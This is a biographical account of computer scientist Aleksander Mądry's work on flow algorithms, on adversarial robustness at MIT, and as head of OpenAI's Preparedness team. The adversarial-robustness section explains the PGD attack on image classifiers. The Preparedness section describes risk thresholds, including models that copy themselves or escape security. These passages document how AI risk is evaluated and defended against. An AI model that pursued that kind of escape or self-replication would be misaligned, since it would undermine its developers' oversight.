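# Aleksander Mądry: A Professional Biography

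## From Wrocław to EPFL: Studies and Graph Algorithms, to 2015

Aleksander Mądry is a Polish computer scientist. He became known around 2010 for fast algorithms for problems on networks. After joining the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2015, he turned to machine learning and became a leading researcher on the reliability of trained models. In 2023 he joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to set up its Preparedness team, whose job was to measure catastrophic risks from the company's most advanced models. OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning in July 2024. He left in May 2026 and announced his return in October 2026, to work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

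### Education and first posts

Mądry is from Wrocław and earned degrees at its university in computer science in 2006 and theoretical physics in 2007. According to JPT's *Doing Machine Learning the Right Way*, a reprint of an MIT profile, he was a keen video gamer who enrolled in computer science to program his own games. "I actually never thought I'd become a scientist," he said. Then he joined friends in a few theoretical computer science classes and fell in love with the theory of algorithms.

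MIT was his first choice for graduate school. He took a master's degree there in 2009 and a doctorate in 2011, under Michel Goemans, a major figure in optimization, and Jonathan Kelner, who had just joined the faculty. The title of his thesis, *From Graphs to Matrices, and Back*, summarizes his method in those years fairly well. He would turn a question about a network into linear algebra, solve it, and translate the answer back to the network. Mądry lists two prizes for the thesis on his web page: MIT's George M. Sprowls Award for the best doctoral theses in computer science and an honorable mention for the Association for Computing Machinery's Doctoral Dissertation Award.

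He was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research New England in 2011–2012 and an assistant professor at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, from 2012 until early 2015. Most of his work at that time was still on graphs. *Aleksander Madry*, an MIT School of Engineering profile from the end of the EPFL period, describes this work as using a mix of combinatorial and linear-algebraic techniques.

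### Graphs, running time and maximum flow

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and links that join pairs of them, such as junctions joined by streets or computers joined by cables. Researchers write n for the number of vertices and m for the number of links, and they judge an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with n and m. O(n²) means at most some constant times n² steps, and Õ also leaves out logarithmic factors, which grow very slowly. Reading the input already takes about m steps, so a running time close to m is about the best possible.

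In the maximum flow problem, every link in a network has a capacity, and the task is to send as much as possible from one vertex, the source, to another, the sink, without exceeding any link's capacity. Whatever flows into an intermediate vertex must flow out again. The related minimum cut problem is to find the links of least total capacity whose removal separates the source from the sink. That total capacity always equals the maximum flow. Many other tasks reduce to maximum flow, including bipartite matching, which can be used to pair as many applicants as possible with jobs they can do.

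In 1975 Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan gave an algorithm that takes O(n^(3/2)) steps when all capacities are 1 and the graph is sparse, meaning that m is a constant multiple of n. In 1998 Andrew Goldberg and Satish Rao came close to that time for arbitrary capacities. Progress on the exponent then stalled, even for algorithms allowed to return a flow slightly below the maximum.

### The electrical-flow algorithm

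*Electrical Flows, Laplacian Systems, and Faster Approximation of Maximum Flow* (2010) gave an algorithm with a running-time exponent below 3/2 for approximate maximum flow in undirected graphs, where links carry flow either way. Mądry wrote the paper with Paul Christiano and Kelner at MIT, Daniel Spielman at Yale and Shang-Hua Teng at the University of Southern California. It won a best-paper award at STOC 2011, one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science.

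The idea is to treat each link as a resistor and send current from source to sink. Among all flows of a given size, the electrical flow has the least energy, which is the sum over all links of resistance times the square of the flow. Finding it means solving a particular kind of linear system, and a line of work begun by Spielman and Teng had made it possible to solve such systems approximately in nearly linear time. The electrical flow conserves flow at every vertex, as a proper flow must, but it can overload some links.

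The algorithm corrects this over many rounds:

1. Give every link a weight of 1 and choose a target amount F.
2. Set each link's resistance to its weight divided by the square of its capacity, plus a small extra term that keeps any resistance from getting too low. Compute the electrical flow of size F.
3. Raise the weight of each link in proportion to its congestion, which is its flow divided by its capacity. A badly overloaded link gains a lot of weight and a lightly used one almost none.
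4. Repeat, and at the end take the average of all the flows.

If the energy in any round is too high, F is more than the network can carry, and the search continues with a smaller F.

A small network illustrates the correction. One link joins the source directly to the sink, and a path of two links joins them through a third vertex. Every link has capacity 1, and the target is 2 units of flow. If every link has resistance 1, the path has a total resistance of 2. Current divides in inverse proportion to resistance, so the path carries 2/3 of a unit and the direct link carries 4/3, which exceeds its capacity by a third. Raising the direct link's resistance to 2 makes the two routes equal, so each carries 1 unit and the total of 2 is the maximum flow.

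The real algorithm takes smaller steps and does not reach the right resistances so exactly, so it averages the flows from different rounds. If the direct link's resistance had jumped to 4, the link would carry 2/3 and the path 4/3. That is wrong in the opposite direction from the first round, but the average of the two rounds is again 1 on each.

The proof that averaging works in general compares the growth of a single link's weight with that of the whole network's. In each round, the flows on the links are, on a weighted average, at most slightly over capacity, so the network's total weight grows slowly. A link that stayed overloaded would gain weight much faster and eventually outweigh the whole network. This is impossible because the total includes the link's own weight, so the link's average flow must come down to its capacity.

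The number of rounds depends on the worst overload possible in a single round, which can be large in the simple version. Christiano and colleagues describe a network with k parallel paths of k links each, plus one direct link, all of capacity 1. With k = 100, the maximum flow is 101, but the first electrical flow of that size puts 50.5 units on the direct link and about half a unit on each path. Overloads can therefore be on the order of √m, which means about √m rounds. Each round takes about m steps, so the total is again about m^(3/2).

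They solved this by deleting the overloaded link. Without the direct link, the network above still carries 100 of its 101 units, and the electrical flow spreads evenly. The improved algorithm permanently removes any link whose overload exceeds a limit of about m^(1/3). It removes few links, because each one holds a sizeable share of the network's energy, so cutting it raises the resistance between source and sink by a corresponding factor, and that resistance is bounded. About m^(1/3) electrical flows are then enough, for a total running time of about m^(4/3).

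Combined with an existing sampling technique, the method finds a flow within a fraction ε of the maximum in Õ(m·n^(1/3)·ε^(−11/3)) steps. The earlier bound, from Goldberg and Rao's algorithm, was Õ(m·n^(1/2)·ε^(−1)). The smaller exponent on n gives a tenfold gain at a million vertices, ignoring hidden constants, but the dependence on ε is much worse. At an error of 1 percent, the new bound is smaller only above about 10^32 vertices, so nobody would have run this version over the old one. The result mattered as evidence that linear algebra could get through a barrier that had stalled combinatorial methods for 35 years.

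In 2013 Jonah Sherman, and independently Kelner with another group, improved the running time to m^(1+o(1))·ε^(−2), where the exponent of m approaches 1 as the graph grows. Both results built on Mądry's 2010 single-author paper on fast approximation algorithms for cut problems.

### Exact flow and the exponent 10/7

None of these methods was likely to give exact answers. Their running time grows with a power of 1/ε, but exact answers, or any progress on directed graphs, require it to grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Mądry (2013), in *Navigating Central Path with Electrical Flows*, therefore turned to interior-point methods, a standard family of optimization algorithms that meet this requirement. An interior-point method starts from a poor but valid solution and moves towards the optimum along a curve called the central path. Each step requires solving a system of linear equations. For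 flow problems that system again describes an electrical flow, as Samuel Daitch and Spielman had shown in 2008, so a step takes time of about m. The general theory guarantees that the method needs only about √m steps, so the exponent of the total running time is again 3/2.

Mądry tied the length of each step to the electrical flow. The more closely the flow resembles the current solution, the further the method can safely move. Where the two differ greatly on a few links, he perturbs those links, which refines the deletion trick of the earlier paper. He also adds auxiliary links that help the network conduct. With these changes, about m^(3/7) steps are enough, and the total running time is Õ(m^(10/7)), or roughly m^1.43.

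The theorem covers directed graphs in which every capacity is 1. It also gives the same running time for bipartite matching, where the record for sparse graphs dated from 1973. The √m limit on steps applied to interior-point methods in general, and to Mądry's knowledge no one had broken it before for a natural optimization problem. The numerical gain is modest, since for a million links m^(3/2) is less than three times m^(10/7). The paper won a best-paper award at FOCS 2013, the other main theory conference. In 2017 he and three co-authors extended the exponent 10/7 to unit-capacity flow with costs on the links and to shortest paths with negative lengths.

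In 2022 Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng, Yang Liu, Richard Peng, Maximilian Probst Gutenberg and Sushant Sachdeva surpassed this result too, solving exact maximum flow, with general capacities and costs, in m^(1+o(1)) steps. They kept the interior-point framework but replaced a modest number of electrical flows, each taking about m steps, with a great many tiny corrections. Each correction reroutes flow around a single cycle, and a data structure quickly finds the next good cycle. *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles* (Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues, 2026) simplifies that data structure and speeds it up. According to *Multiplicative Weights for Mixed Block Constraints and Maximum Multicommodity Flow* (2026), as of November 2026 no algorithm for general flow with costs had closed the small gap between "almost linear" time, m^(1+o(1)), and "nearly linear" time, Õ(m).

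### The travelling salesman and the k servers

Two other results from these years concern problems where the aim is a provably good answer, not a fast route to the best one.

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every vertex of a network. In the asymmetric version, the trip from A to B may be longer than the trip back, as in a city with one-way streets. In 2010 Mądry, Goemans, Arash Asadpour, Shayan Oveis Gharan and Amin Saberi gave an algorithm whose tour is at most O(log n / log log n) times as long as the shortest one. Their paper won a best-paper award at SODA, a leading conference on algorithms. The algorithm first solves an easier problem that allows fractions of links, which gives a lower bound on the length of any tour. From the fractional solution it draws a random tree that connects all the vertices and is "thin", which means that however the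 network is divided in two, the tree crosses the divide only a limited number of times relative to the fractional solution. The algorithm can then complete the thin tree into a tour without adding much length.

Ola Svensson, Jakub Tarnawski and László Végh later used a different approach to find the first algorithm with a constant ratio, one that does not grow with n. Their constant was 506, which is far from practical, whereas log n / log log n stays under 10 for any graph a computer could hold. Vera Traub and Jens Vygen reduced the constant to 22 and then 17, and Vygen alone reduced it to below 14.7. Hajiaghayi and Yun (2026) lowered it to about 12.26 in *A Common Improved Bound for Asymmetric TSP and Path TSP*.

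Work on thin trees has also resumed. The 2010 team's work showed that trees of constant thinness would also yield a constant ratio, but in May 2026 it was still unknown whether such trees always exist. *Thin Trees for Near Minimum Cuts* (2026), which appeared that month, settled only the case of the smallest cuts. Hajiaghayi and Yun cite a later OpenAI preprint that constructs trees of constant thinness efficiently but does not specify the constant.

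The k-server problem is like dispatching k repair vans in a city without knowing where future calls will come from. Calls come in one at a time, a van must drive to each immediately, and the goal is to keep the total distance low. The competitive ratio compares the distance driven with what a planner who knew every call in advance would drive. Without randomness, the ratio cannot be better than k, and Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1995 that 2k − 1 is achievable. Randomness should help a great deal, as it does in simple cases, but nobody had managed to exploit it for general maps.

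*A Polylogarithmic-Competitive Algorithm for the k-Server Problem* (2011), which Mądry wrote with Nikhil Bansal, Niv Buchbinder and Joseph Naor, gives an algorithm with a competitive ratio of Õ(log² k · log³ n) for k servers on a map of n points. This improves on the earlier ratio of 2k − 1 unless n is exponentially large in k. The algorithm replaces the map with a randomly chosen tree that roughly preserves distances, decides at each fork what fraction of the servers belongs on each branch, and converts the fractions into actual moves, which increases the ratio by a constant factor. The paper won a best-paper award at FOCS in 2011.

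Mądry and four co-authors, among them Sébastien Bubeck, improved on this result in 2018, cutting the ratio to O(log² k · log n). Researchers had long expected that O(log k) was possible on every map, until Bubeck, Christian Coester and Yuval Rabani proved in 2023 that on some maps no randomized method can do better than order log² k. Huang (2026), in *The HARMONIC Online k-Server Algorithm Is poly(k)-Competitive*, cites an OpenAI preprint that reaches O(log² k) whatever the size of the map, which leaves only the constant factor to improve. For methods without randomness, Coester, Koutsoupias and Zbysiński (2026), in *The k-server conjecture is true*, proved the conjecture that a ratio of exactly k is always achievable.

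## MIT and MadryLab: Making Machine Learning Reliable, 2015 to 2023

Mądry returned to MIT in 2015 as an assistant professor in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. He received tenure in 2018, became a full professor in 2020 and took the Cadence Design Systems professorship of computing in 2021. Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, had given MIT $5 million to endow a chair in AI, machine learning or data analytics.

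In 2015 Mądry received a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for junior faculty. He received a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2016 and a Google research fellowship in 2017. In 2018 the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science gave him its Presburger Award for young scientists, and he gave an invited lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Rio de Janeiro. The lecture was about maximum flow, although by then most of his group's new papers were about machine learning.

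### A new subject and a new group

When Mądry arrived, much of MIT was excited about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He wondered how well people understood it. Deep learning got results, he said in the profile that JPT reprinted, but "no one actually understood how and why". His teaching changed along with his research. In fall 2015 he taught a course on graphs, linear algebra and optimization, and in spring 2018 he taught one called Science of Deep Learning.

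Mądry's research group, MadryLab, grew partly out of his work on algorithms. Dimitris Tsipras and Adrian Vladu wrote a 2017 paper on scaling matrices with him, and both also worked on the group's best-known machine-learning paper. By 2019 the core of the group was Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar, Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and Brandon Tran, who wrote many of its papers together. Tsipras and Santurkar later went to OpenAI, and Ilyas joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University. Eric Wong, who worked with the group on making networks easier to debug, became a professor at the University of Pennsylvania.

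Much of their work tested explanations that the field had accepted without much evidence. One such explanation concerned batch normalization, a standard step that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Most researchers thought it helped by keeping the distribution of those signals stable. In 2018 Santurkar, Tsipras, Ilyas and Mądry made the distribution unstable by adding noise after the rescaling, and the networks still trained about as well. They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the network's parameters change.

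### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in the brightness of each pixel and returns a score for each possible label. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example.

A very simple model has the same weakness. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat", a negative total means "dog", and a certain cat picture scores 0.2. An attacker who can shift each input by at most 0.03 does the most damage by lowering every input that has a positive weight and raising every input that has a negative one. Each shift lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so all 1,000 lower it by 0.3. The score falls to −0.1 and the answer becomes "dog", although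 no single input has changed much. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01, so a model can handle random noise well and still fail against an attacker.

### Adversarial training

By 2017 researchers were publishing many defenses, most of them aimed at particular attacks, and nobody could be sure that a stronger attack would not get through. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by defining what a successful defense would achieve. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimize the average loss L, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an image x with label y. They replaced this with a min-max objective:

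min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. In the main experiments, it contained every change that alters no pixel by more than a limit ε. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the most damaging allowed change. In the outer minimization, the defender looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss stays low even at the inner maximum, no allowed change can fool the model. Formulations of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s, and they suited Mądry's background in optimization.

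The hard part is finding that maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed range. An earlier attack by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy took a single large step uphill. Mądry's group used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small ones:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, it indicates whether brightening or darkening will raise the loss.
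3. Move every pixel a small fixed amount in that direction.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In adversarial training, the network learns from the altered image with its correct label, and the process repeats with new attacks on the updated network. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the researchers used seven PGD steps, so each update of the network needed about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

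To check whether PGD was missing much higher peaks, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different peaks of almost equal height. They conjectured that a network that resisted PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients. They acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out an isolated higher peak, so the accuracies they reported were measured against known attacks and are not proven minimums.

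When the limit was large, networks trained against the single-step attack learned to handle only the narrow set of images it produced and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label, even when they had enough capacity to learn the ordinary task. A network needs more capacity to represent a boundary that keeps a margin around every image, because that boundary is more complicated than one that merely separates the images.

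The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In a transferred attack, the attacker has no access to the target network and prepares the images on a different one.

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Strongest transferred attack | 95.4% | 64.2% |
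| Strongest attack with full access | 89.3% | 45.8% |

An ordinary MNIST network got 99.2 percent of unaltered images right but only 6.4 percent after the single-step attack, so the gain on MNIST was very large. On CIFAR-10, the group's network still failed on more than half of the attacked images. It also did worse on unaltered images than an ordinary network of the same design, which got 95.2 percent right. The group called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

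The group published the code and invited other researchers to attack the two networks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, where the group's paper also appeared. They broke six completely and one partly, mostly because these defenses had only made useful gradients hard to find. They did not break adversarial training with PGD, and this did a lot to make it the standard method.

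Progress since then has been slow. In 2024, seven years after the original paper, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used much more computation and large numbers of synthetic images to train one of the strongest defended networks. It correctly classified about 74 percent of CIFAR-10 images under attacks with the same limit on changes.

### The features experiment

Adversarial training did not explain why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy blamed the nearly linear behavior of networks around any image, and other researchers blamed overfitting or the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. On most of these accounts, adversarial examples are flaws that better models might not have. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that many adversarial examples come from real patterns in the data that people cannot see.

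They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A feature can be useful without being robust. In the model with 1,000 inputs, suppose that each input leans towards the right answer by 0.02. Together these leanings produce the score of 0.2, enough to classify well, but shifting each input by 0.03 can reverse every leaning. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does nothing to discourage such features.

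To test this on real images, the group trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then used PGD to change each training image slightly until the network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and relabeled the image as that class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. They trained a second network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

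When they picked the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 63.3 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for training on the original data. When they instead moved every label to the next class on the list, so that all the cats became "deer" and all the deer became "dogs", accuracy was 43.7 percent. This lower result is more convincing because a network that learned from the visible content of these pictures would label cats as deer and get almost every test image wrong. The correct answers must therefore come from what the tiny changes added. Gabriel Goh pointed out that with random labels, the changes can also carry a little visible information. On a version of the larger ImageNet collection with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9 percent with random labels and 64.4 percent with shifted labels, compared with 96.6 percent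 for normal training.

The group also ran the opposite experiment, using an adversarially trained network to rebuild each training image so that it kept mainly the features that network relied on. A new network trained normally on the rebuilt images got 21.9 percent of test images right under attack. Under the same attack, a network trained normally on the original images got none right, and one trained adversarially on them got 70.9 percent. Changing the data therefore recovered only part of the benefit of adversarial training, but it showed that the data, and not just the training method, contribute to networks' weakness against such attacks.

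Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that the experiment depends on how one finds the adversarial examples. He showed that some are quirks of a single network by looking for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. The altered images fooled the target network 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for ordinary PGD. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The new network got 2.5 percent of normal test images right, compared with 23.7 percent with ordinary PGD, and mostly learned the shifted labels, as one would expect if the changes carried no useful information.

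Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the result and replied that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the quirks will not solve the problem. They added that Nakkiran's finding fits their explanation of why attacks so often carry over from one network to another: different networks learn the same fragile features, and changes that avoid those features do not carry over. The reply is sound, but it defends a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. More recently, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the way networks pack more features into a layer than it has neurons.

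Mądry thought these models had not learned the task their designers had in mind, despite their high test scores, though he said in the profile that "people often think these models are superhuman."

### Data attribution

From about 2022 the group worked on data attribution, which traces a model's behavior, including patterns nobody intended it to learn, to particular training examples. Ilyas, Sung Min Park, Engstrom, Guillaume Leclerc and Mądry introduced datamodels that year. To analyze a model's output on one test image, they trained many networks on random subsets of the training data and recorded how the output varied. They then fitted a simple formula that starts from a constant and adds a fixed weight for each training example in the subset. Each weight estimates how much that example's presence raises or lowers the output. The formula predicted outputs well for networks trained on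 new subsets, but the method required hundreds of thousands of networks for CIFAR-10 alone. TRAK, which Park, Kristian Georgiev, Ilyas, Leclerc and Mądry published in 2023, needs only a handful. It treats a trained network as approximately linear in its parameters, computes a gradient for each training example and compresses these gradients by random projection. A standard formula for linear models then gives the weights. This made attribution practical for larger image models and for language models, though it relies on the linear approximation.

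### Policy work and testimony to Congress

Mądry also directed MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning and co-led the MIT AI Policy Forum, which connected researchers with policymakers. On March 8, 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT's release, he testified before a House subcommittee on technology. The other witnesses were Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Scott Crowder of IBM, and Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

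Drawing partly on his research, Mądry (2023) told the subcommittee in *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* that the new language models still relied too heavily on their training data and that attackers could still manipulate them. ChatGPT, for example, answered that a pound of feathers weighs the same as two pounds of gold, probably because a well-known riddle about equal weights appears so often in its training data. He called such risks real but manageable.

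He also warned against thinking of these systems as human. Some laws require people to explain decisions they make about others, such as refusals. If a chatbot is asked for its reasons, it may give a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it produced its answer. He concluded that lawmakers could not just extend rules written for people and would need a separate technical and legal framework.

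His most distinctive argument was about what he called the AI supply chain, in which the few companies that can afford to build the largest models supply many others that build products on top of them. A company might buy a hiring tool to screen job applicants that combines models from several other firms, all built on the same base model. If the base model is biased against graduates of a certain high school, every tool built on it may be too, and those graduates would have trouble finding work anywhere. Ordinary software is also built in layers, but Mądry argued that this arrangement suits AI less well because connecting two AI systems can change how each behaves, their training data may overlap in ways nobody has noticed, and neither comes with reliable performance guarantees. The finished product might therefore fail even if everyone involved took reasonable care, and it would be unclear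 who was liable.

Mądry made most of his recommendations in answers to questions, recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Advances in AI* (2023). He called regulation an important tool but advised against rushing it. He said the government should start by asking companies what goals their algorithms serve, how anyone would know whether the algorithms meet those goals, and how the public could have a say in choosing the goals. He also said it should not "abdicate" AI to large technology companies, whose priorities differ from its own. He wanted agencies to use AI on their own problems because he thought people learn the technology best by applying it. He taught a three-day MIT course on AI for national security leaders and spent half of it on organization and management, which he saw as the Defense Department's main obstacle to adopting AI.

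Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, doubted that the government would act quickly, given its record on social media. Mądry said he had the same worry. Mądry's advice did not really solve that problem, since companies would have little reason to answer hard questions without some prospect of rules.

Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, asked whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. Mądry said he was "not too worried" about a Terminator-style scenario. He was more concerned about companies spreading AI as widely as possible for profit, with effects like those of social media, and about children trusting ChatGPT instead of learning to reason. But he shared Schmidt's fear of military systems that act within a millisecond, too fast for people to judge. Later that year, he took charge of OpenAI's work on measuring catastrophic risks.

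## Head of Preparedness at OpenAI, 2023 to 2024

Mądry joined OpenAI in May 2023, two months after testifying to the House. *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023) gives this date in its summary of a report by The Information. He took leave from MIT and kept his professorship.

That October OpenAI announced the Preparedness team, with Mądry as its head. The announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, listed questions for the team, such as how dangerous OpenAI's most advanced models would be in the wrong hands and what thieves could do with a stolen copy. The team would test models for dangerous abilities, forecast how those abilities would grow, and write a policy for handling them.

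OpenAI also offered $25,000 in software credits for each of the ten best descriptions of a plausible catastrophic misuse it might have overlooked. Hundreds of people entered, and about 70 percent of them pointed to persuasion, including online radicalization and political influence. The winning ideas ranged from setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country to tampering with a patient's medication.

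### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day. Mądry resigned that night, as did Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and Szymon Sidor, a researcher at the company for seven years. Jon Victor and Amir Efrati reported the three resignations in The Information, citing several people with knowledge of the situation.

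Altman formally returned on November 29, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*. He confirmed Mądry's return in his message to staff, which OpenAI published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. He thanked "Jakub, Szymon, and Aleksander" and wrote that he was "so happy they have rejoined". Mądry was therefore away for less than two weeks.

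Victor and Efrati saw the resignations as a sign of deep disappointment with the board and of old divisions over safety. The head of the company's risk team had left in response to Altman's dismissal, so those divisions did not simply separate safety staff from everyone else.

### The first Preparedness Framework

Mądry explained his plans in *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk dated December 9, 2023. OpenAI's Safety Systems team tried to stop people from abusing the company's products, while its Superalignment team worked on the danger that AI systems might turn against people. Preparedness would study how the harm that malicious people could do with AI was changing, and how to contain it. In practice, it also tracked whether models could act on their own.

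He told his staff that elaborate scenarios were useful for finding new risks, but that the team eventually had to be able to say whether a risk was real yet. He thought they needed especially good grounds for saying it was not. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), written for a Senate forum that same week, he promised to move the discussion from hypothetical scenarios to measurements and forecasts. "We really need to have science," he told Axios, which covered the result in *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

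OpenAI published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18, 2023. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. The team was to rate every advanced model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories. The table summarizes the two upper levels. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to revise them.

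| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all kinds of software, or invents and carries out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat, or an expert develop a new one | Helps anyone create a known threat, helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job itself with laboratory equipment |
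| Persuasion | Is as persuasive as a person able to change opinion across a whole country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Model autonomy | Does new machine-learning work that is a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the outside world, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research entirely on its own |

The procedure had five steps:

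1. Test the model without safeguards, using the prompts and extra training most likely to bring out dangerous abilities. Repeat the tests during training, including whenever the effective computing power behind the model more than doubles.
2. Give the model a rating in each category.
3. Add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting access to trusted users. Then repeat the tests and rate it again.
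4. Release the model only if the second rating is Medium or lower in every category.
5. Develop it further only if the second rating is High or lower in every category. Work that makes the model safer may continue regardless.

The first step somewhat resembles Mądry's work at MIT, where his group judged a defense by the strongest attack it could find. If the first rating was High, OpenAI had to tighten security, because someone who stole the model could get around its safeguards. If it was Critical, the company also needed dependable evidence that the model would not begin such dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to.

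The limits also applied to forecasts. In one of OpenAI's examples, the team discovers a better way of prompting models and predicts that the next model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then has to stop training that model until it has safeguards that will keep the second rating at High or below.

Mądry's team ran the tests and reported every month to a new Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company. The group made recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designated made the decision, and the board could reverse it. The leadership could also act without consulting the group. Mądry could therefore warn of risks but could not stop a release himself.

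At his December talk, an audience member objected that a group made up only of OpenAI employees would be biased. Mądry agreed that groupthink was a danger but said the group would also draw on outside opinion. The Framework also promised independent audits, but OpenAI's leadership would decide on them, as on everything else.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document and thought it better than he had expected. But he found it vague in places, noted that it would work only if people honored its spirit, and thought the thresholds for Critical were too high. On autonomy, for example, a model that can already escape OpenAI's security is Critical by definition, and by then it may be too late to stop work on it, so much depended on accurate forecasts.

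### The study of biological threats

The team published its first major experiment on January 31, 2024, as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Tejal Patwardhan was the first of its 13 authors and Mądry the last. The experiment tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, helped people plan a biological threat more than the internet alone did.

They recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could use GPT-4 as well. The biologists given GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone on five tasks, each covering a different stage of the process. The experts who graded the answers did not know who had used GPT-4.

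On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. Participants did not work faster with the model or find the tasks easier. The researchers found that none of the differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

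That last finding depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. If researchers run 20 tests and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each, they should expect about one false alarm by chance. The team used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each result needs much stronger evidence. In a footnote, the team acknowledged that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only total accuracy and therefore needed no correction.

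Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the study should not have used the correction for multiple comparisons. He wrote that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many possible effects without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He added that with only 25 people in each of the four groups, the lack of a significant result was no evidence that the model was safe.

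The researchers had already acknowledged part of Marcus's criticism. They wrote that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, while in this field missing a real danger could do far more harm, and that their groups were too small to detect anything but very large effects. Marcus was right about the test, but a significant result would not have shown that the help was dangerous, because nobody had established how many extra points would indicate danger.

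The scores are also hard to interpret. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who knew most of the answer could score about the same as someone who knew none of it. The study measured access to information, not the ability to make anything in a laboratory.

In June 2025, OpenAI executives expected some successors to its reasoning model o3 to reach a High rating for biological risk, Fortune (2025) reported. The company then gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices.

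### Reassignment

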